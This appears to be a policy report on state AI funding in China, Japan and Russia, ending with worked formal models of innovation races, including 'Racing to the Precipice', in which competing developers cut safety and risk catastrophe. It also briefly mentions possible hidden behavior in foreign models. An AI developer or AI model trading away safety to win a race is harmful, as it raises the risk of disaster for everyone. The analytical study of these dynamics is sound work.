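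Another method is to count what government guidance funds have invested. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) cites an estimate of $184 billion invested in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, though the funds were far bigger at the end of the period than at the start. The estimate covers purchases of shares but not grants, vouchers or cheap electricity. CSET's much lower figure for 2018, a few billion dollars, covered only research and development. The two estimates are compatible because they measure different kinds of spending.

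China's government probably spends more on AI than America's. Recorded Future, a security research firm, judged this likely in early 2025, even counting spending by American state governments. The US federal contracts and grants that Stanford HAI counted average about $1.7 billion a year. Even a tenth of Bank of America's figure for Chinese government spending would be three times that. The comparison leaves out American tax breaks for data centers, which could narrow the gap.

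### One-fifth or one twenty-third

Published ratios of China's total AI spending to America's disagree widely. The Huxiu essay puts China's spending at less than a fifth of America's and gives no source. Its argument closely follows one that Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias made for CFIR, a Greek foreign policy council, but their essay contains no such ratio. The most likely source is a Reuters commentary, *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. It compared Bank of America's high estimate for China in 2025, $98 billion, with the yearly American spending that the consultancy Bain expected over the rest of the decade, which works out at about $490 billion. With the low estimate for China, $84 billion, the ratio falls to about a sixth.

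The other ratio comes from Stanford HAI, whose index counts private investment in AI companies. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* puts the 2025 totals at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports that BMI, Fitch's research arm, has used the same ratio, but BMI is probably repeating Stanford's calculation, so this shouldn't count as a second finding.

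Most of the disagreement comes from the Chinese amount, which changes by a factor of eight between the two calculations, while the American amount changes by a factor of 1.7. Private investment leaves out most government money and what Alibaba or Tencent builds from its own revenue, which are the main ways China pays for AI. Stanford HAI itself warns that the private figures probably understate China's total. The one-fifth figure is a better guide to how much computing power a country is buying, while the ratio of 23 is more useful to a startup looking for investors.

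Both ratios are also becoming outdated. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs (2025) expected China's top internet companies to spend more than $70 billion that year, about a ninth as much. Government money would add to the Chinese total, but closing the gap would take far more than Bank of America's estimate.

### State money in Chinese laboratories

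Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the clearest case of a leading developer that took state money. The company, which grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory, received about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) within three weeks in March 2025 from investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. That July, two Shanghai state investors agreed to invest up to 1 billion yuan more. Baichuan raised money from public funds in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen in 2024, and Shanghai's state investment company backed StepFun.

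DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, by contrast, funded the company through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it had no outside investors when its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, grew mainly on money from Alibaba, Tencent and venture capital firms, including about $800 million from Alibaba during 2024. Public money may still have reached Moonshot indirectly, since guidance funds invest through private venture firms.

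China's big internet companies fund their AI models with money from their other businesses. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned 160 billion yuan ($22.7 billion) of capital spending for 2026, mostly on AI, according to Stocktwits' *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals* (2025). A state entity owns 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and appoints one of its directors, which gives the government influence over the company but has little to do with funding its models.

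Several of the Chinese developers best known abroad relied mostly on private money, though they also benefited from public universities and power grids. That could change as models cost more to train. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese AI firms have trouble raising capital from outside the state. A startup that can't find private investors may accept a city's offer along with its conditions. Researchers have studied whether state investment improves the companies that receive it.

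### The dispute over Beijing's aims

Some Chinese laboratories aim to build AGI, and some public money funds research toward it. The dispute is over whether the national leadership organizes its spending around that goal.

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, medicine, science and public services, and that Beijing is not seeking general AI. He describes China as running several races at once, in the efficiency of models, their adoption and their use in physical machines. Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* and GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* also find that Beijing puts broad use of AI ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. The Five-Year Plan also gives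 priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with more uncrewed and autonomous systems, according to Janes.

Cheap open-weight models fit this strategy. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) concludes that the United States and China are running very different races, partly because Chinese developers offer efficient models for little or nothing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that these models lower the cost of putting AI into factories, warehouses and robots, which then produce real-world data. In 2024, the same commission urged Congress to fund an AGI Manhattan Project.

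The case that Beijing seeks general AI starts with institutions that have the term in their names. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with government support. Its director, Zhu Songchun, proposed in 2023 that China treat general AI as it once treated its nuclear weapons and first satellite. That year, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI, though they dealt largely with computing power, data and uses for large language models. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes a platform that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced in 2021 as a basis for "autonomously controllable AGI", and reports plans to extend the approach nationwide.

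CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but enough dealt with possible precursors of AGI for CSET to call China's claims to be working on it genuine. The papers establish that scientists were trying, but not how much the leadership cared, since a large country with many AI researchers will have some who work on almost anything.

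Johnson makes the broadest claim, arguing in a Jamestown Foundation article (2025) that Beijing treats frontier breakthroughs and adoption across the economy as "two inseparable pillars" that strengthen each other. Johnson also reads AI Plus as tying frontier models to China's goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

The Jamestown argument has some merit. The Wuhan project rests on the idea that large models won't reach general intelligence from stored data alone and need to act in the physical world. If that is right, factory robots are part of the path to AGI, and Chan's evidence for adoption also supports the view that Beijing is seeking AGI. If general AI comes instead from ever larger training runs, most of the spending on robots is irrelevant to reaching it. The argument's weakness is that almost any AI spending would count as pursuit of AGI, and it is hard to see what pattern of spending would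 show that Beijing was not seeking it.

The documents support Chan's view. They set percentage targets and deadlines for AI adoption, but only call for exploring general AI. His statement that AGI isn't the goal is slightly too strong after the 2026 plan, since officials rarely put a technology into a Five-Year Plan by accident. Still, governments write "explore" when they want to keep an option open without promising results. The Huxiu essay describes a similar attitude in China, where people see AGI as the ultimate aim but expect it to take longer and doubt that language models will get there.

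China's visible spending also suggests that it is not racing to general AI. The research program that followed the 2017 plan cost only about $300 million and went to dozens of small projects, according to the skeptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a written debate over whether China is racing to AGI. Later sums are far larger, but they are spread across chips, data centers and many companies. Beijing would also have little reason to slow its companies down if it were racing, yet it has warned them against "disorderly competition" in AI, Reuters reports, because it fears the overcapacity that has plagued solar panels and electric cars.

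However, low spending can reflect constraint as well as choice. Chan himself attributes China's path partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough advanced chips would first put its money into making them, as China's largest fund does. But Beijing would also fund chipmaking if it only wanted a supply of chips for factories and phones that American officials couldn't cut off, so the fund doesn't show whether Beijing seeks AGI.

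Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) is one sign that some in China think the country is investing too little. If the leadership came to agree, its allocation of computing power should change. The Five-Year Plan provides for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". A decision to build one and give most of its capacity to a single developer for training would be much better evidence that the state is racing toward general AI than anything in the plans so far. Spreading the same chips among provinces, universities and factories would support Chan's account.

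## Japan and Russia: paying for domestic models from behind the leaders

Neither Japan nor Russia has a frontier model, but both governments are paying for models that their own companies build and control, so that no foreign supplier can cut off access. Governments often call this sovereign AI. Japan pays mainly through publicly announced subsidies. In Russia, much of the work takes place inside Sber, a state-controlled bank, so less of the cost appears in the national budget.

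### Japan's AI law and basic plan

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that is meant to promote the technology and contains no fines. The law created an AI headquarters made up of the cabinet, with the prime minister in charge, and requires the government to write a basic plan. Companies have a duty to cooperate with official policy. If an AI system violates people's rights, the government can investigate and advise the developer, but it can punish someone only under another law.

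The first basic plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Like China's AI Plus initiative, it sets adoption targets, initially for half the public to use AI and later for 80%. In a government survey for fiscal 2024, only about 27% of people said they had ever used generative AI.

### GENIAC's computing grants

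Most of the money for Japanese models comes from METI, the ministry of economy, trade and industry, and from NEDO, an agency that funds industrial research. Since February 2024 they have run GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge. Companies and universities propose models, and the program helps the winners pay for computing and brings them together to exchange experience. The first development cycle ran from February to August 2024 and the third ended in March 2026, according to METI. The fourth has 16 projects.

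According to NEDO, the agency started GENIAC within an older program for post-5G telecommunications, so someone searching Japan's budget for AI might easily miss it.

Six to eight months of subsidized computing is enough to train a modest model or adapt an existing one to medicine or law, but not to get a team anywhere near the frontier. NEDO's overview of the follow-up project, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, acknowledges that Japan's specialized models are still built on foreign foundation models (large, broadly trained models that others adapt). It links this to Japan's digital deficit, the amount by which the country's payments abroad for software, cloud services and online advertising exceed its earnings from them. The deficit was more than 6 trillion yen in 2024.

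### Noetra

On June 30, 2026, Japan's government chose a company called Noetra to build one much larger model. Noetra will receive 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) in subsidies for fiscal 2026 alone, Asia Times reports. The total could reach 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years, with later payments tied to progress, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026).

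METI would pay about 39% of the maximum in the first year, leaving an average of 153 billion yen for each of the other four. It can stop if the first model disappoints, but by then it will have committed more than a third of the money. The first payment is over seven times the $320 million that the US Department of Energy awarded for the Genesis platform and its models. Japan had tried a national AI project before, the Fifth Generation computer program of the 1980s. Among current programs, this is an unusually direct case of a state paying for one big model.

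Noetra's core members are SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony. In all, 44 companies and organizations have invested, many of them manufacturers, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI startup with experience in controlling robots, has also invested, and its engineers will work on the model alongside SoftBank's (Preferred Networks, 2026).

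SoftBank Group, whose telecom subsidiary helped found Noetra, had invested more than $30 billion in the American frontier lab OpenAI by the end of 2025. That is about five times the most Noetra can get from the Japanese government.

The project, named FRONTia, has two tracks, according to GENIAC (2026). Noetra develops the model. AIST, a national research institute, leads exploratory work on theory and new architectures with partners in Japan and abroad. NEDO describes three stages of development:

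1. a model that understands Japanese well, reasons and follows instructions;
2. a model that also understands images, video and sound;
3. a "world" model that can perceive physical space and predict what will happen in it.

The first stage needs much the same abilities as any general-purpose language model. If this stage succeeds, Japan will have a domestic chatbot-class model whether or not the robots work. The first release could come before fiscal 2026 ends in March 2027, with an improved version every year after that, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026).

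NEDO plans to release the trained weights (the model's parameters) within Japan while the project is still running. A national limit on downloads would probably not hold, since any user could send the file abroad. But a leak would matter little if foreign developers already had something better.

Noetra will begin on computers run by providers in Japan. According to Japan Industry News, it plans to build its own machine with Nvidia, using about 27,500 Rubin chips. Construction would start in April 2027, and the machine would be operating by June 2028. OpenAI used roughly four times as many chips to train GPT-6 Astra, though the counts aren't directly comparable because chips differ in speed. Noetra's machine would also arrive almost two years after Astra did.

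### Why the model is for robots and factories

Physical AI means AI that controls machines in the real world. A robot fetching a metal part must connect a spoken instruction with what its cameras see, work out where the part is, predict how it will move when gripped, and adjust if it slips. A model can learn very little of this from internet text, so developers need recordings of machines and people at work. Japan's manufacturers are well placed to make them. Noetra and AIST intend to improve the model each year with data from manufacturers and other companies.

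The best argument for Japan's choice is that a latecomer has poor odds against chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, but somewhat better odds in a field where the leaders are also short of data. However, China's robot-training laboratories are already producing such data. And a Japanese manufacturer that has spent decades perfecting a production line may not want to share recordings of it with a venture that its rivals partly own.

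Japan's shrinking working-age population gives the government a domestic reason too. The government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). In 2024 the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation, some 450,000 of them in Japan. The target is very ambitious, even though simpler machines in shops and hospitals may make up much of it.

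Another reason to fund domestic models is the fear of losing access to foreign ones. Noetra's Tanba, quoted in Asia Times, warned that a factory where AI controls the production line could stop if a change in foreign law or international affairs suddenly restricted the AI's use. Replacing that software would take much longer than replacing a chatbot, because engineers would first have to test it on the factory's equipment.

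### Public computers, Rapidus and the 370 trillion yen

Japan also pays for computing directly. In January 2025, AIST opened ABCI 3.0, a machine with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, to researchers and companies. In 2024, METI offered the cloud company Sakura Internet up to 50 billion yen toward its own AI computing.

Japan gives more state money to chip factories than to AI models. Rapidus, founded in 2022, is trying to make some of the world's most advanced chips in Hokkaido with technology from IBM, and aims to begin mass production in 2027. Under a plan from November 2025, state support for the company would reach about 2.9 trillion yen by the end of fiscal 2027, nearly three times the ceiling on support for Noetra. Rapidus could eventually supply Japanese AI developers, but Noetra's planned machine depends on an American chip designer.

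These sums are small beside the 370 trillion yen (about $2.3 trillion) of planned public and private investment sometimes cited in discussions of Japan's strategy. Noetra's maximum subsidy is less than 0.3% of that total, which is about three times the national government's entire budget for fiscal 2026. Companies would have to supply most of the money, and they would have made some of those investments without a government plan. The subsidy is therefore the better figure for comparisons with other governments.

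### Russia's strategy and its budget

Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The strategy runs to 2030, and supporting research and development is one of its primary goals, according to HSE, a Moscow university with an AI research center. The 2019 text also called for fundamental research toward "strong" AI, able to solve varied problems as people do. Russia had made general AI a stated research aim seven years before it appeared in a Chinese Five-Year Plan. The numerical targets Russia added in 2024 cover more ordinary things, such as computing power, graduates and adoption by companies.

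Russia aims to raise the combined capacity of its supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030. On paper, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would reach 1 exaflop at the reduced precision that developers commonly use for training, though it would take about 15,000 at the stricter precision of scientific computing. Japan's ABCI 3.0 already exceeds 1 exaflop several times over at reduced precision.

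A national project called Data Economy, which began in 2025, provides part of the money for the strategy, which does not itself set a budget. When Putin announced the project in February 2024, he promised at least 700 billion roubles over six years, about $7.6 billion at the time. Only a portion can go to AI, because the project also covers internet access, cybersecurity and digital government services. By comparison, Noetra alone could receive $6.2 billion in less than six years.

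On November 26, 2026, Putin proposed updating the strategy, which ends in 2030. Izvestia (2026) describes this as an update to 2036. An English summary from Russian state media says the existing strategy runs through 2036, which is probably a mistake.

### Sber and Yandex

Sber is Russia's largest bank, and the state owns half of it plus one share. It released the GigaChat chatbot in 2023 and organizes AI Journey, the annual Moscow conference at which Putin speaks about AI. In 2024, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, accompanied Putin around an exhibition that included GigaChat, according to the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024).

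Russian public support for AI is hard to measure because Sber can fund AI development from its banking profits. The state receives half of any dividend, so when the bank spends a billion roubles on chips instead of paying it to shareholders, the state gives up half a billion. No AI budget records that loss. Sber also expects to earn something from its models, so counting the whole loss as a subsidy would be wrong.

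Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, is a private company. Its current model, Alice AI, was shown alongside Sber's GigaChat assistants at the 2025 conference, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia’s AI ambitions*.

A model from a Russian developer isn't necessarily wholly Russian. In 2025 Yandex disclosed that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the parameters of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. This saved a great deal of computing, but Yandex can do so again only if Chinese companies keep publishing good models.

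Putin has asked for more independence than that. At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026, he called for the full cycle of developing and training foundation models to be carried out independently of foreign algorithm libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out PyTorch, a software library from Meta that much of the world's AI research uses. Russian engineers could write a replacement, but they would spend years building tools that others get for free.

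### The draft AI law and Russian values

A draft federal law on the state regulation of AI use appeared in Russia in March 2026. Putin said at the November conference that Russia should set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behavior of its foundation models while avoiding excessive prohibitions, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

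Putin's worry about how models behave is partly political and cultural. He said that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly suggests them to millions of people. He urged scientific and cultural institutions to digitize more material so that domestic models could learn Russian values, Kommersant (2026) reports. This gives the Kremlin a reason to pay for a domestic model even if a foreign one is better. The Kremlin controls television and has an obvious interest in what chatbots tell people about the war. Japan wants its model to understand Japanese, but its AI law doesn't prescribe values for the model.

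### Chips, emigration, power and war

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies cut off legal sales of advanced chips to Russia, and Nvidia left the country. Russian buyers still obtain some through intermediaries, at higher prices and without the manufacturer's normal support. A company that needs a few hundred chips can tolerate this, but it is a bad way to assemble tens of thousands of matching chips for a training run.

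The invasion also drove out IT specialists. Russia's digital minister estimated in December 2022 that about 100,000 of them, a tenth of the total, had left that year and not returned. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) dates the damage to 2014, when the seizure of Crimea isolated Russian academics just as modern AI was taking off.

The breakup of Yandex shows how much Russia lost. Its Dutch parent sold the Russian business in 2024 and became Nebius, led by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh. Nebius builds AI data centers outside Russia. In 2025 it signed a contract worth more than $17 billion to supply Microsoft with computing power, over twice what Putin had promised for the whole Data Economy project.

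Russia is also short of electricity, and Putin has ordered the development of large and small nuclear plants for AI. Kommersant adds that he wants public-private partnerships to build data centers quickly. Reactors take years to build, so they will supply little power for the next few generations of models.

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data centers belonging to Sber and Yandex. The sites accounted for roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services were running again by November 11, but full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex recovered about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

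Data centers also run ordinary websites, storage and banking, so the strikes did not necessarily destroy 11% of Russia's AI computing. Their lasting effect may be on where companies build data centers. Developers prefer to train a large model on many chips in one place because the chips constantly exchange data. Spreading the chips among several sites makes each site a less valuable target but slows training, and moving them far from Ukraine requires sites with power and fast network connections.

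### Military AI

Russia has concentrated on uses of AI that don't need a frontier model. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia that had lost contact with its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians. Dubow writes that this may be the first time Russia deployed a drone that could aim and detonate entirely under the control of its onboard AI. He argues that Russia is becoming a leader in military machine learning while lagging in general models.

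Progress in military AI is largely separate from progress toward general AI. A drone's software has to recognize a vehicle or a person quickly on a small chip, and it improves with battlefield footage, which Russia has plenty of. None of that helps a model do accounting or write programs. Military success could even slow Russia's work on general AI, since both need the same scarce engineers and chips. The Kremlin does connect the two in its policy, and at the April meeting Putin tied domestic AI to national defense.

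### Putin's "ruler of the world" and its revision

In his best-known statement about AI, Putin told students on September 1, 2017, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*). He added, in a part many retellings omit, that he wouldn't want anyone to monopolize the field and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead. In 2019 he said that whoever secured a monopoly in AI would rule the world. By 2023 he was promising to fight a "dangerous" Western monopoly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly*.

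Putin returned to the subject at AI Journey on November 26, 2026, and Russian news outlets disagreed about whether he had changed his view. The business outlet RBC ran the headline *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), or "Putin revised his words about the 'ruler of the world' in AI." It reported him as saying that even the newest models don't guarantee superiority and that people and autonomous systems have to work well together. But Infox reported in *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро — Путин* (2026) that he had warned that the countries leading in AI would become rulers of the world, and had recalled saying so ten years ago.

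He most likely repeated the old line and then qualified it. A report by the state agency Sputnik supports the second part, giving his view that having the latest generation of AI doesn't guarantee technological superiority. Life.ru (2026) reports that he went further at an investment forum on December 1, arguing that it was practically impossible to keep AI technology within one corporation.

The change is convenient for Russia's president because his country has no frontier model, but he also gave an economic reason for it. In November he said that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive, that their commercial success isn't assured, and that banks lending to such projects are taking a risk. He was speaking at an event hosted by Sber, which is both a bank and a model developer. He also said Russia should be at the forefront of AI, so he has mostly kept the ambition to lead but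 is willing to spend less on it.

### A place in the race or insurance

Japan's industry ministry says it wants to catch up with the United States and China, but its budget is too small for that aim. Noetra's maximum of $6.2 billion over five years is less than 1% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. The money could give Japan a good position in robotics if factory data turns out to matter as much as Noetra hopes. For general AI, it makes more sense as insurance against being cut off from foreign AI.

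Putin defends Russian models in almost the same terms as Noetra's Tanba. In November he said Russia must avoid a situation in which someone abroad "presses a button" and everything stops working. This has largely happened to Russia already, and Kommersant quotes him complaining that foreign partners "simply left", leaving Russian enterprises in difficulty. Russia is therefore replacing what it has lost. Japan is paying for protection against a cutoff that its alliance with Washington makes unlikely.

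A domestic model protects its users if an American company withdraws its service, but not if Nvidia's chips stop arriving, a problem Russia already faces. If Japan lost its supply, it could keep running its existing machines but would slowly fall behind. Rapidus is meant to reduce that risk, but not for years.

A much cheaper policy is to use open-weight Chinese models, which any company can adopt today, whatever happens to relations with Beijing. If those models are enough, Noetra's trillion yen is mostly wasted as insurance. There are three arguments for spending it anyway. The next Chinese model might not be open. Few outsiders can tell whether a foreign model has hidden behavior, and Putin himself has warned that foreigners might use software covertly for their own purposes. Finally, a country needs engineers who have trained a large model if it is ever to build one in an emergency. This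 last argument seems the most persuasive for Japan, because the engineers' skills remain useful even if Noetra's first models are mediocre.

What general AI turns out to do will determine how far a domestic model can lag behind the leaders and still protect its country. A factory can run well on a two-year-old model. But if the first country to reach general AI gained the power that Putin described in 2017, a model two years behind would not protect Japan or Russia.

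## How a rival changes spending and caution: the formal models

Putin's 2017 remark describes a winner-take-all contest. Economists have studied such contests for more than forty years as patent races, in which companies spend money pursuing a discovery that only one of them can own. More recent models add the danger that a hurried winner causes a disaster for everybody. These models help to check whether a claim about the race follows from its assumptions, but they can't predict when general AI will arrive.

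### What a rival does to spending

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, describe a developer that spends x a year until somebody succeeds. The spending buys a hazard rate, h, which is the chance per year that the developer succeeds if no one has yet. Call the prize V, the yearly discount rate r (how fast money loses value by coming later) and the sum of all developers' hazard rates H. Leaving aside any entry fee, the developer's position is worth

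(hV − x) / (r + H)

The numerator is the developer's expected winnings in a year minus its spending. The denominator converts that yearly amount into a total, which shrinks as H grows because the race will probably end sooner. A rival changes only H, but this is enough to raise spending, because a developer that moves slowly could then lose the prize altogether instead of just winning it later.

Suppose the hazard rate h is 0.01 times the square root of annual spending x, so quadrupling spending doubles the chance of success. Let V be 1,000 and r be 0.05. A lone developer then does best by spending 13.4 a year, which gives a hazard rate of 0.0366 and an expected wait of 1/0.0366, or 27.3 years. Two rivals settle at spending levels where neither gains by changing its own. Under a joint plan, they choose the spending that maximizes the combined value of their positions.

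| | Each spends per year | Expected wait | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 13.4 | 27.3 years | 268 |
| Two rivals | 16.7 | 12.2 years | 367 |
| Two developers with a joint plan | 9.5 | 16.2 years | 382 |

The inputs are invented, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Adding a rival cuts the expected wait by 15 years. Eleven of those years come from having two teams at work, which would also happen under the joint plan. The other four come from rivalry itself, which leads the developers to spend 75% more per year than the plan requires.

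The prize in the formula is what the developers believe winning is worth. If both thought it was worth 2,000, each would spend 59 a year and the expected wait would fall to 6.5 years. A politician could therefore speed up the race by convincing two countries that the winner will rule the world, even if that is false.

Whether a rival raises spending depends on when firms pay for their research. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, which Lee and Wilde were revising, firms paid up front, and each invested less as rivals multiplied. A firm that loses the race can't recover what it paid up front, but it can stop paying yearly costs. AI developers have both kinds of cost. Building a data center is closer to Loury's case, although a losing company can still use it to serve customers, and paying researchers is closer to Lee and Wilde's.

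The formula assumes that the race ends with a single discovery, which fits general AI badly. Developers don't agree on what would count as that discovery, and they earn money from each AI model along the way. Doraszelski (2003) also points out that in formal models of this family, what a firm learned from past research has no bearing on its current efforts, whereas AI laboratories build on what they learned from their last AI model.

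Rivals also copy each other. Suppose the winner could keep only 600 of the 1,000 and the loser gained the other 400 by copying. Each would then spend 4.4 a year instead of 16.7, and the expected wait would be nearly 24 years, longer than under the joint plan, because each developer would partly be waiting for the other to do the work. The formula leaves out that copying can also speed up research by saving a follower from repeating work already done. The argument that rivalry brings general AI sooner is therefore strongest if the winner can keep its discovery to itself for a long time.

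### Close rivals and distant ones

The two rivals in the example are equals, but *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race over time in which luck affects each firm's progress, so one can pull ahead. In the model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. When the firms are nearly level, a lucky step can decide who wins, so extra effort makes more difference to a firm's chances. A follower far behind would need a long run of luck, and another million dollars barely changes its odds, so it eases off and the leader can too.

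Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that even a tiny head start is enough to keep the follower out in the extreme case where both firms would lose money if they both kept going until the discovery.

*Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory experiment with almost the same title as Harris and Vickers' paper, gave their theory only limited support. Leaders invested no more than followers who were moderately behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not have the predicted effect. In the theory's favor, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that average effort was highest among tied players.

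The theory implies that Japan and Russia should spend little on catching the leaders, which matches what they do. It doesn't explain why they pay for domestic models at all, because in a simple patent race only the winner gets anything. A domestic model has value even to the country in last place, because it insures against being cut off from foreign models.

*Two Ways to the Top* gives another reason for a trailing firm to stay in the race. Firms in its model can choose standard research, which costs a follower more the further behind it is, or a "crazy" technology, which is less likely to succeed but whose cost doesn't grow with the gap. A follower that is far enough behind switches to the crazy technology, and one success puts it in the lead. Japan's bet on factory data is somewhat similar, if training on physical work turns out to be a shortcut to general AI and not just a way to make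 better robots.

The theory also implies that the leaders will ignore Japan and Russia. OpenAI has little reason to work faster because of Noetra or GigaChat, and much more reason to worry about a company a few months behind it, whether in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models caution rather than spending. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins by building the first powerful AI.

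The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as the disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times the enmity. Against that, the cut makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals μ/(en), up to the limit of 1. With μ set at 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

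| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk. Knowing more about the teams' capabilities usually does too, though less obviously, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. But if capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own, extra teams lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. When enmity and the range of capabilities are both small, it can be safer for each team to know every team's capabilities than to know only its own.

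The number of teams to count in the formula is hard to determine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on general AI in 37 countries, including several programs run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72 had no realistic chance of winning, so the number to count is far smaller.

The model also has a single finish line, and each developer chooses its level of safety only once. Real developers release one system after another and can correct mistakes between releases. The model therefore overstates the danger if early failures are small enough to learn from, and understates it if every release carries its own risk of disaster.

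### Which laggards cut corners

A follower that has given up on winning has no reason to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a follower does take them. Two states gain technical knowledge over time and choose between using a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the follower is fairly close behind, it uses the technology early to get ahead. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

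By this reasoning, China is the best candidate for the dangerous kind of laggard while the United States leads, and the United States would become a candidate if it fell slightly behind. Japan does not qualify because it is an American ally and would lose little from an American victory. Russia is hostile enough but too far behind.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The result supports the idea that falling behind makes a competitor more reckless, but it may not apply to governments, where generals or safety engineers can overrule a risky decision.

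Stafford and his coauthors also found that making a technology safer can backfire, because a state that was avoiding the riskiest version may decide to use it once it becomes somewhat less dangerous.

### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so the stronger state usually wins but can lose. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by skimping on safety.

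Luck also changes how knowledge of a rival's capabilities affects safety. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open knowledge is safer than secrecy except in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. Not knowing even one's own capability remains at least as safe as knowing it, though no government could choose that.

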